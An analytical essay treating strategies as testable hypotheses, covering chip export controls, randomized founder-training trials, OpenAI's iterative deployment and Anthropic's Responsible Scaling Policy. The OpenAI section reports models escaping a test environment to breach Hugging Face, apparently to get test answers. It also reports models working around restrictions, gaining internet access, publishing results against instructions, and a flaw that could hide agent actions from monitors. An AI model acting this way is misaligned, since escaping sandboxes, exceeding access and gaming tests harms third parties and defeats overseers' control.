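Evidence about the middle of the causal chain is more useful. If the controls matter, Chinese developers should complain about a shortage of chips, and they do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. This is a hoop test, and passing it adds little support, because developers almost everywhere want more chips. Stronger evidence would be a record of a company postponing or shrinking a particular model because it could not get the chips.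 In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a case close to this, in which DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. But the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, so the delay was partly due to Beijing's policy.

A short lag would not show that the controls had failed, either. Chinese developers can train their models partly on American models' answers, which helps them catch up on benchmarks with fewer chips. A chip shortage might limit how many customers a company can serve or how many experiments it can run, which benchmarks don't measure. For a strategy aimed at military power, those limits may matter more than benchmark scores.

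The most promising approach is probably the one that worked for Iraq, which is to compare parts of the single case. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the controls began, while other Chinese developers had few. If a lack of computing power is holding Chinese developers back, those with large stocks of chips should have fallen behind less than similar ones without them, and the difference should have narrowed as the old chips became obsolete. Similar developers are hard to find, though, because a company with the money and foresight to buy 10,000 chips early probably had other advantages.

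## Trials in which founders were taught to test their business plans

Researchers can randomly assign people to different ways of making a strategy, although they cannot randomly assign countries to strategies. Rumelt likened a new strategy to a scientific hypothesis, and management scholars at Bocconi University in Milan have tested whether founders do better when they treat their business plans as hypotheses.

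### The 2016 trial in Milan

Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2019), in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, randomly divided 116 Italian start-ups into two groups and followed them for about a year. According to Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, none of the founders had developed or tested their idea much, and on average they had spent less than a year working in or with a start-up.

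Both groups attended ten sessions on how to get feedback from the market and judge whether an idea was feasible. They learned to interview customers, build prototypes and fill in the business model canvas, a one-page chart of how a company makes money. Only the treated group also learned to write down a theory of why the business should work, derive hypotheses from it and test them rigorously. The control group followed its own intuitions. Because both groups were trained, the trial did not test how either kind of training compares with none. In another trial in the series, instructors also taught founders to set clear thresholds for reaching a conclusion. For example, a founder might decide to go on only if 20 of the first 100 visitors to her web page leave an email address.

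Innovation Growth Lab's summary reports that after nine months, 49 per cent of the treated founders had moved to a different idea at least once, against 21 per cent of the control group. Similar shares had given up, 40 per cent of the treated founders and 35 per cent of the control group. Treated firms were no more likely to have earned any revenue, but their revenue came earlier and was higher on average. Camuffo told Todesco, in *Entrepreneurs Who Think Like Scientists Get Better Results*, that the study had shown the headline to be true.

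### Three more trials

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues repeated the experiment in Milan, Turin and London and pooled the results with those from 2016 (*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, 2024). The Turin trial had more technology companies, and the London trial included established small firms. Each instructor taught both kinds of class, at different times, and founders who knew one another were put in the same group so that they could not pass the treatment on to the control group. Research assistants telephoned the founders about every four weeks for up to 16 months (nine in London).

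One London founder who sold consumer electronics shows what the treatment added. His theory was that customers knew little about technology and only wanted to solve a particular problem. If so, products should sell better when advertised as solutions to those problems. He advertised some memory cards as solutions for specific devices and left the ads for the others unchanged. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

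The table gives the estimated effect of the treatment in each trial. The *p*-value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least that large if the treatment had no effect.

| Trial | Firms | Gave up the idea (percentage points) | Number of major changes of course | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 (0.65) | +0.26 (0.02) | +€10,799 (0.13) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 (0.04) | +0.01 (0.86) | +€1,517 (0.14) |
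| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 (0.08) | −0.47 (0.19) | +€3,254 (0.03) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 (0.04) | −0.04 (0.59) | +€12,228 (0.16) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 (0.001) | −0.05 (0.49) | +€6,999 (0.03) |

None of the later trials reproduced the main finding of the 2016 trial, that treated founders change course more often. In the pooled data, treatment raised the chance of changing course exactly once by 8.3 percentage points and lowered the chance of changing course more than twice by 3.7 points. It had no clear effect on the chance of changing course twice.

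The effect on quitting was too small to detect in the 2016 trial but appeared in all three later trials. Treated founders also quit about 2.7 weeks earlier.

The revenue result is much less secure than its *p*-value suggests. Average revenue was about €15,750, but the standard deviation was about €83,000 because many firms earned nothing and a few earned a lot. In a simple comparison of two equal halves of the sample, the standard error would be

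2 × 83,000 / √759 ≈ €6,000

which is nearly as large as the estimated effect of €7,000. One company earned almost €1.5 million, enough by itself to raise its group's average by nearly €4,000. Camuffo and colleagues get a smaller *p*-value mainly because they cluster the errors by instructor, trial and type of training, a method that can exaggerate certainty when the clusters are few. The same rough check leaves the effect on quitting at almost three times its standard error.

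The treatment also changed the founders' thinking only slightly. Research assistants scored each founder from 0 to 5 on how far they reasoned from theories and tests, and the treatment raised the score by 0.32. Since the instructors knew which method they were teaching, some of the effect may have come from their enthusiasm for it.

### Why treated founders quit sooner

Camuffo and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. Let *p* be the founder's estimate of the chance that her current idea will succeed, *q* her estimate for the best idea she could try next, and *t* the lowest chance she would accept.

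- If *p* > *t*, she commits to the current idea.
- If *p* < *t* and *q* > *t*, she switches to the next one.
- If both are below *t*, she gives up.

They think the method has two effects. A founder with a theory can rank her ideas before trying them, so she starts with the best and expects less from each later one. This "efficient search" leads to one early change of course and few afterwards. Writing down a theory also reminds her how many other ways things could turn out, so she demands better odds before committing, which they call "methodic doubt". Suppose her current idea has a 30 per cent chance of success and the next one 45 per cent. She will switch if she requires 40 per cent, but give up if doubt raises her requirement to 50 per cent.

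Camuffo and colleagues' model fits the data, but it would also have fit a fall in quitting. In the model, efficient search makes quitting less likely while methodic doubt makes it more likely, so they could have explained a fall by saying that search had the stronger effect. They built the explanation after seeing the results, and they ask for a more direct test.

The explanation had also changed before. The 2016 trial proposed that the method makes founders' judgements more precise, so they pursue fewer bad ideas and abandon fewer good ones. *Small changes with big impact*, a draft paper on 250 founders, attributed the extra closures to a narrower spread in founders' predictions of what their businesses were worth. An earlier version of the replication, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported that the method led to fewer changes of course, whereas the published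 paper reports that more founders made exactly one. By Lakatos's standard, the new explanation still has to predict something. Researchers could test it by asking founders, before and after training, what chance of success they would need to carry on. If methodic doubt is at work, the treated founders' answers should rise more than the control group's.

In *Learning to Quit?*, a separate American team (Bailey, Fehder and colleagues, 2024) followed 553 science and technology start-ups in 12 shared workspaces. Their trial didn't teach the hypothesis method, but it provides evidence on quitting. Every company received $1,000, and a randomly chosen group also received six four-hour sessions condensed from a business school's entrepreneurship course. After three years, 26 per cent of the trained companies were still operating, compared with 34 per cent of the others.

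Quitting is an improvement only if the idea was bad, and nobody can observe how an abandoned company would have done. Bailey and colleagues therefore looked at venture capital, which trained companies should have been less likely to raise if training had merely discouraged founders. Trained companies were 8.5 to 10 percentage points more likely than untrained ones to raise it, even counting companies that had closed, and their peak workforce was 21 to 28 per cent larger. A 2026 version of the study also reports higher revenue among the trained companies that survived.

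This is the best evidence that people were dropping the right ideas, but the course also told founders how much growth they would need to attract investors, so some may have just become better at raising money. The trained American founders were also less likely to change direction, although this result was uncertain once the analysis accounted for businesses that had closed.

General business training therefore seems to make founders quit sooner, even without lessons in hypothesis testing. The control groups in Italy and London had already received general training, so the ten-point difference there is the additional effect of the hypothesis method.

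### The theory-based view

The trials belong to a wider school of thought about where good strategies come from. Felin and Zenger (2017), in *The Theory-Based View*, define a firm's strategy as a set of contrarian beliefs and its own theory of which problems to solve and how to create value.

Felin and Zenger ask how a firm can make an unusual profit. If everybody can see that an asset is valuable, buyers will bid up its price until there is little profit left in owning it, so the firm has to see a use for the asset that others have missed. Most scholars of strategy had explained this by luck or by other people's mistakes. Felin and Zenger argue that a theory tells people what to look for, and they compare this to a frog that won't recognise a cricket as food unless the cricket moves. In one of their examples, Airbnb, someone had to hold the unusual belief that travellers would pay to sleep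 in strangers' homes before anyone could see a spare bedroom as part of a hotel business.

This view implies that testing is of limited use without a theory. Felin, Gambardella and colleagues (2019) criticised the business model canvas for being too general to help founders write their own hypotheses. Bocconi University lists a trial in which Tanzanian entrepreneurs who used both theories and experiments performed better than those who only experimented, because they made different kinds of changes to their businesses.

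A contrarian theory is also easier to test in one respect, because other people expect a different result. When a travel company and its rivals disagree about whether guests will book strangers' rooms, they learn a lot from the first thousand bookings. But a founder who has learned to doubt may drop an unusual idea after a few discouraging interviews, even though the idea was good and the first customers were wrong. The theory behind the 2016 trial was that the method protects such ideas. The evidence for this is weak, since the effect would show up mainly in revenue.

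The same people have done much of the work on both the theory and the trials. Alfonso Gambardella helped run the Italian experiments and wrote with Felin and Zenger. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one replication of the 2016 trial. That replication is the 2024 paper, which has three authors in common with the original. The database listed no replication of the 2024 paper, with a caution that a missing record is not evidence of failure. A trial of the hypothesis method by a separate team would add more than another by the same group.

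### Whether the findings transfer to governments and AI companies

Because there are many start-ups, researchers could detect an effect that changed the decision of only about one founder in ten. A government that used the same method for one big strategy would probably make the same choice it would have made anyway, and nobody could tell if the method had changed it. A better way of deciding is still worth having when its benefit can't be seen, but the government has to rely on evidence from other people's decisions to judge whether the method works.

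Founders' ability to recover from failure matters more, because the trials' clearest effect was on quitting. A founder who gives up can find a job or start another company. A state can give up a policy but not its need for security, so it has to switch to another policy. The trials' evidence on changing course is less consistent than their evidence on quitting. Some policies are also dangerous to drop by mistake. France could not have scrapped its nuclear submarines in the 1980s to find out whether Moscow would attack. Extra doubt helps when wrongly continuing does more harm than wrongly stopping, as is often the case for a young company with a poor product. When wrongly stopping is worse, a strategist who demands better odds before continuing could do a lot of harm.

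Founders also learn quickly whether they are wrong, and from people with little reason to mislead them. The memory-card seller could find out by comparing his sales, whereas a ruler under sanctions will hide shortages and pretend to be unmoved. Even so, some links in a long strategy can be tested early. The sanctioning governments could check for resold goods and shortages within months, but would have to wait to learn whether the ruler would give in.

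A founder's stopping rule is also private. A minister who announces one gives opponents a date on which to call for her resignation and tells a foreign ruler how long he has to hold out. So she has more reason than a founder to keep the rule vague, or to change it when the date arrives. Giving the rule to an independent body would help with the opponents, and keeping it confidential would help with the foreign ruler.

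A short course can teach founders to state why a plan should work and to look for evidence against it, and founders who do so are readier to drop a plan. This part of the finding depends least on founders' circumstances, but nobody has shown that it holds for ministers or chief executives. If it does, the method would be most useful for parts of a strategy that somebody can test early and abandon easily, such as a pilot programme or a single sanction. The gains in revenue and funding are much less likely to carry over, because they came from founders who could walk away from a bad idea and get an answer within months.

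An AI company resembles a start-up in some of its decisions and a state in others. It has many customers and can withdraw a feature they dislike, so it can test a claim about what users want much as the London founder did. Its claims about how rivals or society will respond are harder to test, because its few rivals are all reacting to one another and society may take years to respond. The company also cannot take back a model's trained parameters once it has published them.

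## OpenAI's iterative deployment as a set of testable claims

OpenAI's main strategy for safety is iterative deployment, which means releasing successive AI systems gradually so that developers and society learn from using them. The strategy rests on the causal claim that gradual release will make the arrival of much more powerful AI safer. OpenAI also makes its money from releases, which gives it a reason to keep believing this claim whether or not it is true.

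### From GPT-2 to GPT-6

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. It withheld the full model because it feared misuse, but gave a few news outlets a demonstration version. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that many academics thought the danger was overblown and some critics suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later released a partial version, and released the full model months after that.

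In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI that is generally smarter than humans, would give people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. They could also work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for instance because releases were accelerating an unsafe race, but it did not say how anyone would measure that balance.

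Two years later, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden leap. A developer who expects a leap can do nothing but practise for it, by treating today's models with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI said it had withheld GPT-2 for this reason. It now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and thought the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one.

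Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had been closely involved in discussions of the GPT-2 release, rejected this account. He said the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He also said that none of the caution came from a belief in sudden AGI, and he thought the post put the burden of proof on anyone who worried about a release.

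Their disagreement affects what the strategy predicts. If the staged release of GPT-2 was an example of iterative deployment, the strategy includes holding a model back until smaller releases have shown that it is safe, but if it was a mistake, the strategy favors releasing a model unless somebody can prove that it is dangerous. Brundage has the better case, because OpenAI did release GPT-2 in steps. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* adds that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, and that the point of a staged release is to test such fears while the developer can still stop.

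By November 2026 OpenAI's position had moved back towards Brundage's. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company said that these requirements slow its releases and that it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

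OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. While a limited number of staff were using it, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way round it. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. It then restored limited access.

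The next day OpenAI disclosed a worse incident, which arose in testing rather than from a release. Its models had escaped from a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) explained that staff had left off the safeguards the company applies to released models because they were measuring how well the models could attack computer systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and they seem to have been trying to get the answers to the test.

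OpenAI then slowed down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) placed its next model, Astra, at "Critical", the highest level of danger in OpenAI's safety policy, for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, with tighter limits on those abilities.

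On 20 September, another research model gained limited internet access during training, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that since July the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents.

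### Five claims in one strategy

Iterative deployment bundles together several claims, and the events of 2026 bear on each of them differently.

| Claim | Mechanism | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use reveals failures that testing misses | People give a model longer and stranger tasks than testers think of | Use exposes serious new failures, and later models repeat them less | Use exposes nothing new, or the same failures return after a fix |
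| Society adapts between releases | People and lawmakers respond to a model they can try | Laws, habits and defences catch up before the next big advance | The gap between what AI can do and what institutions can handle keeps growing |
| Stakes stay low while learning happens | Early models are too weak to do great harm | Failures are small and reversible | Outsiders suffer serious harm while OpenAI is still learning |
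| Releases keep progress gradual | Many small steps replace one large one | Each public model is only a little stronger than the last | Public models jump, or much stronger ones exist only inside the company |
| Release does not speed up rivals | Rivals would have built similar systems anyway | Rivals' launches, spending and methods stay the same after a release | Rivals launch earlier, spend more or copy what OpenAI made public |

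OpenAI has not said outright that its releases do not change how fast its rivals move, but its strategy depends on something close to that, because faster rivals would use up the time that gradual release is supposed to provide.

### Whether use reveals failures that testing misses

OpenAI's experience with the internal model is good evidence that use can reveal new failures, but weaker evidence that the company learned to prevent them. OpenAI replayed a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only cases that OpenAI judged minor. But OpenAI also chose the sessions, and a replay doesn't reproduce the original exactly.

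The July attack complicates the claim, because a test exposed the failure after years of public releases had not prepared OpenAI for it. OpenAI had also built a monitor for long sessions but ran the evaluation without it. In OpenAI's defense, staff left the safeguards off on purpose, to measure what the models could do. But OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered every training and test run that used tools, so it had not applied what it learned from staff use to the setting where the next failure happened.

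The September incident was a partial retest, in which OpenAI noticed an escape much faster than before but did not prevent it. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI also ran the recorded July activity through the new system, which raised an alert at a point more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face.

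OpenAI has some evidence of prevention too. It used the July incident to build a test that gives a model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did. This is learning if the result holds outside the test, though the lesson came from a failed evaluation and not from customers. Two outside groups that study AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, also reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

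### Whether society adapts between releases

Adoption has been fast by ordinary standards. The Pew Research Center found that 34 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT by early 2025, about double the share in summer 2023. But using a chatbot is only a small part of adapting to one. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense". *Observer*'s report that consumers have been slow to take up AI agents also suggests such a gap.

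A lag does not by itself refute the claim. Suppose society needs *T* months to adjust to each major release and releases come *G* months apart. If it can adjust to several at once, it is always *T* months behind. If it has to deal with them one at a time, its lag on release number *n* is

*nT* − (*n* − 1)*G*

With *T* at 18 months and *G* at 6, the lag is 18 months for the first release and 54 for the fourth. Unless 18 months is already too long to go unprotected, only a lag that grows like this would show that gradual release is failing to give people enough time.

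Legislation has followed slowly. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a framework that matches its practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. California passed its law almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, by which time OpenAI had also released GPT-4 and GPT-5. ChatGPT can only partly explain the European rules, since the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

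By autumn 2026 OpenAI itself sounded worried about the pace. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to act quickly during a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favour people protecting computer systems over those attacking them.

OpenAI has also made this claim harder to test. In 2025 it wrote that society finds ways to "co-evolve" with AI, and that daily life would feel surprisingly constant because the way people live has a lot of inertia. Whether society changes quickly or slowly, the result would fit one of these statements.

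The July attack weakens the claim in a different way. People are supposed to adapt to a model by trying it, but nobody at Hugging Face had been able to try the prototype that helped attack them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state was responding to accidents, though, so its reaction does not show that releasing models helps society prepare.

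### Whether the stakes stay low

OpenAI called the July attack "an unprecedented cyber incident", so the low-stakes claim is the one it weakens most. Defenders of that claim can argue that the damage was limited, since OpenAI reported that the models had used four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face, with no sign of wider harm. They can also argue that release would be safer than testing without safeguards, because OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the attack.

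The limited damage only weakly supports the claim, which depends on the models being too weak to do much harm. These models were strong enough to breach another company, Hugging Face, whose own security team detected and stopped them.

Because the attack arose in testing, it shows that keeping a model unreleased is not enough to keep the stakes low, but it does not show that releasing models is dangerous. This is awkward for some of OpenAI's critics too. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have dealt with them, but in this case an internal evaluation did so.

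OpenAI had foreseen part of the problem. Its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on dangerous capabilities, already required safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, whatever the release plans. But in July it had not yet placed any model at that level.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and its first at the Critical level. The stakes are no longer "relatively low" in the 2023 sense, so safety now depends on the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one in ten getting past the refusals would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 per cent. One answered request is not an attack, and OpenAI has other protections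 besides refusals, but the figure shows that safety depends heavily on those protections.

### Whether releases keep progress gradual

Frequent releases let the public see progress in small steps, but they do not make progress itself smoother, because research continues between them. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's next systems would differ so little from the last.

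Events in 2026 support his doubt. In February, OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cyber capability, one level below Critical. About seven months later, it put Astra at Critical. The long-running model also behaved differently in kind from its predecessors, which had stopped at obstacles. OpenAI had allowed for this in 2025, when it wrote that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. This caution is sensible, but it weakens the argument that learning from the current system is the way to make the next one safe.

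The July attack also showed that the public can infer little from releases, since the strongest model involved was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to publish. Holding a model back may keep the stakes lower, but the gap between OpenAI's best model and the public's then grows for as long as research continues. Pausing training as well stops the gap from growing, and OpenAI did so twice, for two weeks and then for eleven days. By late November, OpenAI's *Changelog* pointed developers to a guide for GPT-6.2, so releases were continuing, although version numbers do not show how much changed for the public with each release.

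### Whether release speeds up rivals

Mowshowitz calls ChatGPT a "starting gun" that massively increased interest and spending on AI. He adds that rivals can train their own systems on a released model's answers (distillation), and that releasing models as soon as they are ready encourages other companies to do the same. Google announced its chatbot Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, but it had been developing chatbots for years, so ChatGPT may have sped up Bard's release more than the research behind it. We can't observe what would have happened without ChatGPT, but it is hard to believe that rivals would have moved just as fast.

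A smaller case is clearer because OpenAI did not choose to publish the method. Its long-running model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Researchers had told the model to report only internally, but it posted its method on the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, though other contestants had already seen it. Six later records, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it, including one by Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. This was one method in a small contest, but it shows how quickly others can build on an idea after a brief exposure.

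The July attack provides little evidence about rivals, since OpenAI released nothing, but the pauses that followed are more relevant. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the August slowdown might be the first public case of a leading developer delaying a model specifically over cyber risk. Two months later, OpenAI called for collective action among developers and for governments to change developers' incentives, which makes sense only if companies affect one another's pace.

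### What the paused model shows about the strategy

In its post of 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its experience with the long-running model had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

One can read this as a prediction that came true. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it could not foresee every problem from theory and had to learn from real use. Someone with more faith in testing would have expected the tests to catch the serious failures. Suppose limited use had a 90 per cent chance of exposing something the tests had missed if OpenAI was right, and a 30 per cent chance if the tests were nearly sufficient. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which would raise the probability that OpenAI was right from 50 to 75 per cent.

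Another reading is that no result could have overturned OpenAI's conclusion. If staff had found nothing wrong, OpenAI could have said gradual deployment was working safely. They did find a problem, and OpenAI said gradual deployment had taught it a lesson. It could have treated even a disaster as a reason to learn more. If OpenAI would have drawn the same conclusion from any result, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the conclusion is close to a protective reinterpretation of bad news.

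Each reading is right about a different claim. The episode could have counted against the claim that use reveals what tests miss, but it supported it. However, only OpenAI's own staff used the model. A critic who wanted the company to keep every new model internal for a year would have expected the same result, so the episode gives no reason to prefer public release to a long internal trial. Because OpenAI calls both iterative deployment, a successful internal trial seems to support public release.

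Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment only if it also helps a developer recognise when to stop. OpenAI has done better at this since July than its critics might have expected. It stopped training more than once, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured evidence of safety before continuing any major frontier training run. Results can evidently change what OpenAI does, but it has still not said what result would persuade it that gradual public release is worse than some alternative.

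It would help to decide between the readings if outside testers had the next model before staff started using it, for a similar length of time. If the testers find the failures that staff would otherwise have met later, use adds little to good testing. Mowshowitz (2026) reports a related plan in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR has agreed to search OpenAI's largest training run for failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. That will compare two sets of testers, though, rather than testers with users.

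After each release, OpenAI could also publish the serious failures that customers found and staff had not already met during internal use. If the list is usually long, public release teaches OpenAI something it cannot learn from internal use. If the list is nearly empty, the case for public release has to rest on the claim that it helps society adapt, for which the evidence is much weaker.

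## Anthropic's race to the top as a set of testable claims

Anthropic's strategy depends on changing how its rivals behave, unlike OpenAI's, which works best if its releases have no such effect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that when one company adopts a stricter safety practice, competition leads others to match it, which he calls a race to the top. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, first published on 19 September 2023.

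The original RSP consisted mainly of if-then commitments, which were promises to apply stated safeguards once a model reached a stated capability. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to define them later.

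### Anthropic's verdict on its own policy

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten RSP and reviewed how well the old one had worked. Anthropic had hoped the old RSP would reduce risk through four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Intended effect | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Internal forcing function | Staff build safeguards sooner because the company cannot train or launch a model without them | Worked: the company built better filters and turned on ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 |
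| Race to the top | Other companies adopt similar policies, which grow into industry standards or laws | Worked: OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months, and some governments now require such frameworks |
| Consensus about risk | When a model reaches a threshold, the evidence persuades other companies and governments to act | Mostly failed: Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold |
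| Coordination with governments | Governments see the danger and help by the time the safeguards become too hard for one company | Has not happened: governments moved slowly and gave priority to competitiveness |

Anthropic admitted two failures, which makes its review more believable than a list of successes. But the successes need to be compared with what would have happened without the policy.

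Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite at Anthropic, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). His account of the forcing function is fuller and more mixed. To make the filters hard to get round, people in many departments had to build them into products, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints and decide which customers to exempt. He thinks they would not have done this without something like the RSP, because it made the goal official and known to everyone. He is unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort. He also worries that the security rules drew attention away from ordinary security and towards protecting the model's trained parameters.

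Anthropic cites other companies' filters against biological weapons as a sign that its example spread. But the same filters are a problem for its claim that its policy acted as a forcing function. If companies that the policy did not bind built similar filters at about the same time, Anthropic might have built its own without the policy. Knowing when each company began work on its filters would help settle how much each mechanism contributed.

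### The zone of ambiguity

The consensus mechanism needed a clear threshold. Anthropic was supposed to find that a model had crossed it, apply the safeguards and show everyone else the evidence. Instead, it found what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", in which it can no longer show that a model is safe but also cannot show that it is dangerous.

Its tests for biological knowledge had this problem. Models now pass most of the quick ones, which work like the hoop tests described earlier. Suppose a model that could help someone make a weapon had a 98 per cent chance of passing, and a knowledgeable but harmless model had an 80 per cent chance. A failure would divide the odds that a model is dangerous by ten, but a pass would multiply them by only about 1.2. Once every new model passes, the tests provide almost no evidence about which models are dangerous.

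Slower tests are more informative, but their results arrive late. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial finished. Karnofsky points out that more than nine months after turning on ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The original mechanism therefore combined two thresholds. Anthropic reaches the first when it can no longer rule out danger, and the second when it can convince a sceptical government of that danger. Karnofsky expects a long time to pass between them. During that time, Anthropic would have to pay for its safeguards alone, without a strong argument for asking others to do the same.

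Karnofsky also says that under the old RSP, Anthropic might have had to stop work, possibly for years, if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models hadn't crossed them, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. That pressure makes any such conclusion weaker evidence that a model is safe.

### The dropped promise to pause

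In the old RSP, Anthropic promised to stop training and releasing models if it could not make them safe enough, but the promise always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Most readers thought the promise held whatever Anthropic's rivals did, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for letting people believe it was firmer than it was.

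Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the promise. The company argued that risk depends on what all developers do, so if one careful developer stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It kept its existing safeguards but moved the stricter future ones into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. It also promised a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months on how dangerous its models are.

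Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop the promise openly, but they now prefer it to what they see as the alternatives, which were to keep the promise and fall behind or to keep it and use the exception. They still think a pause would have been a credible alarm, and that a report admitting unacceptable risk will not cause the same reaction if the company carries on. Karnofsky disagrees about the alarm because he expects that a company that paused alone in the current political climate would look deluded and help its rivals raise money.

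Karnofsky also says that bringing about a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. This could be a protective reinterpretation, since he wrote it when Anthropic was giving up the promise. But his account is supported by METR, which helped develop the idea and advised companies in a 2023 publication to leave themselves such an exception. Anthropic can still be criticized for how it presented the policy, and Karnofsky accepts some of the blame for that.

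Anthropic made four smaller revisions by July, including one in early April that said it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. This rules out nothing, since a company can consider a pause and decide against it. Later in April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In May, it rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

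The fourth revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and changed the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic would now consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automation. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold one (9 × 9). The second condition is not met if automation only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, even if progress is much faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic therefore does not have to estimate that counterfactual, but its researchers could come to depend heavily on AI without meeting the condition. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define precisely.

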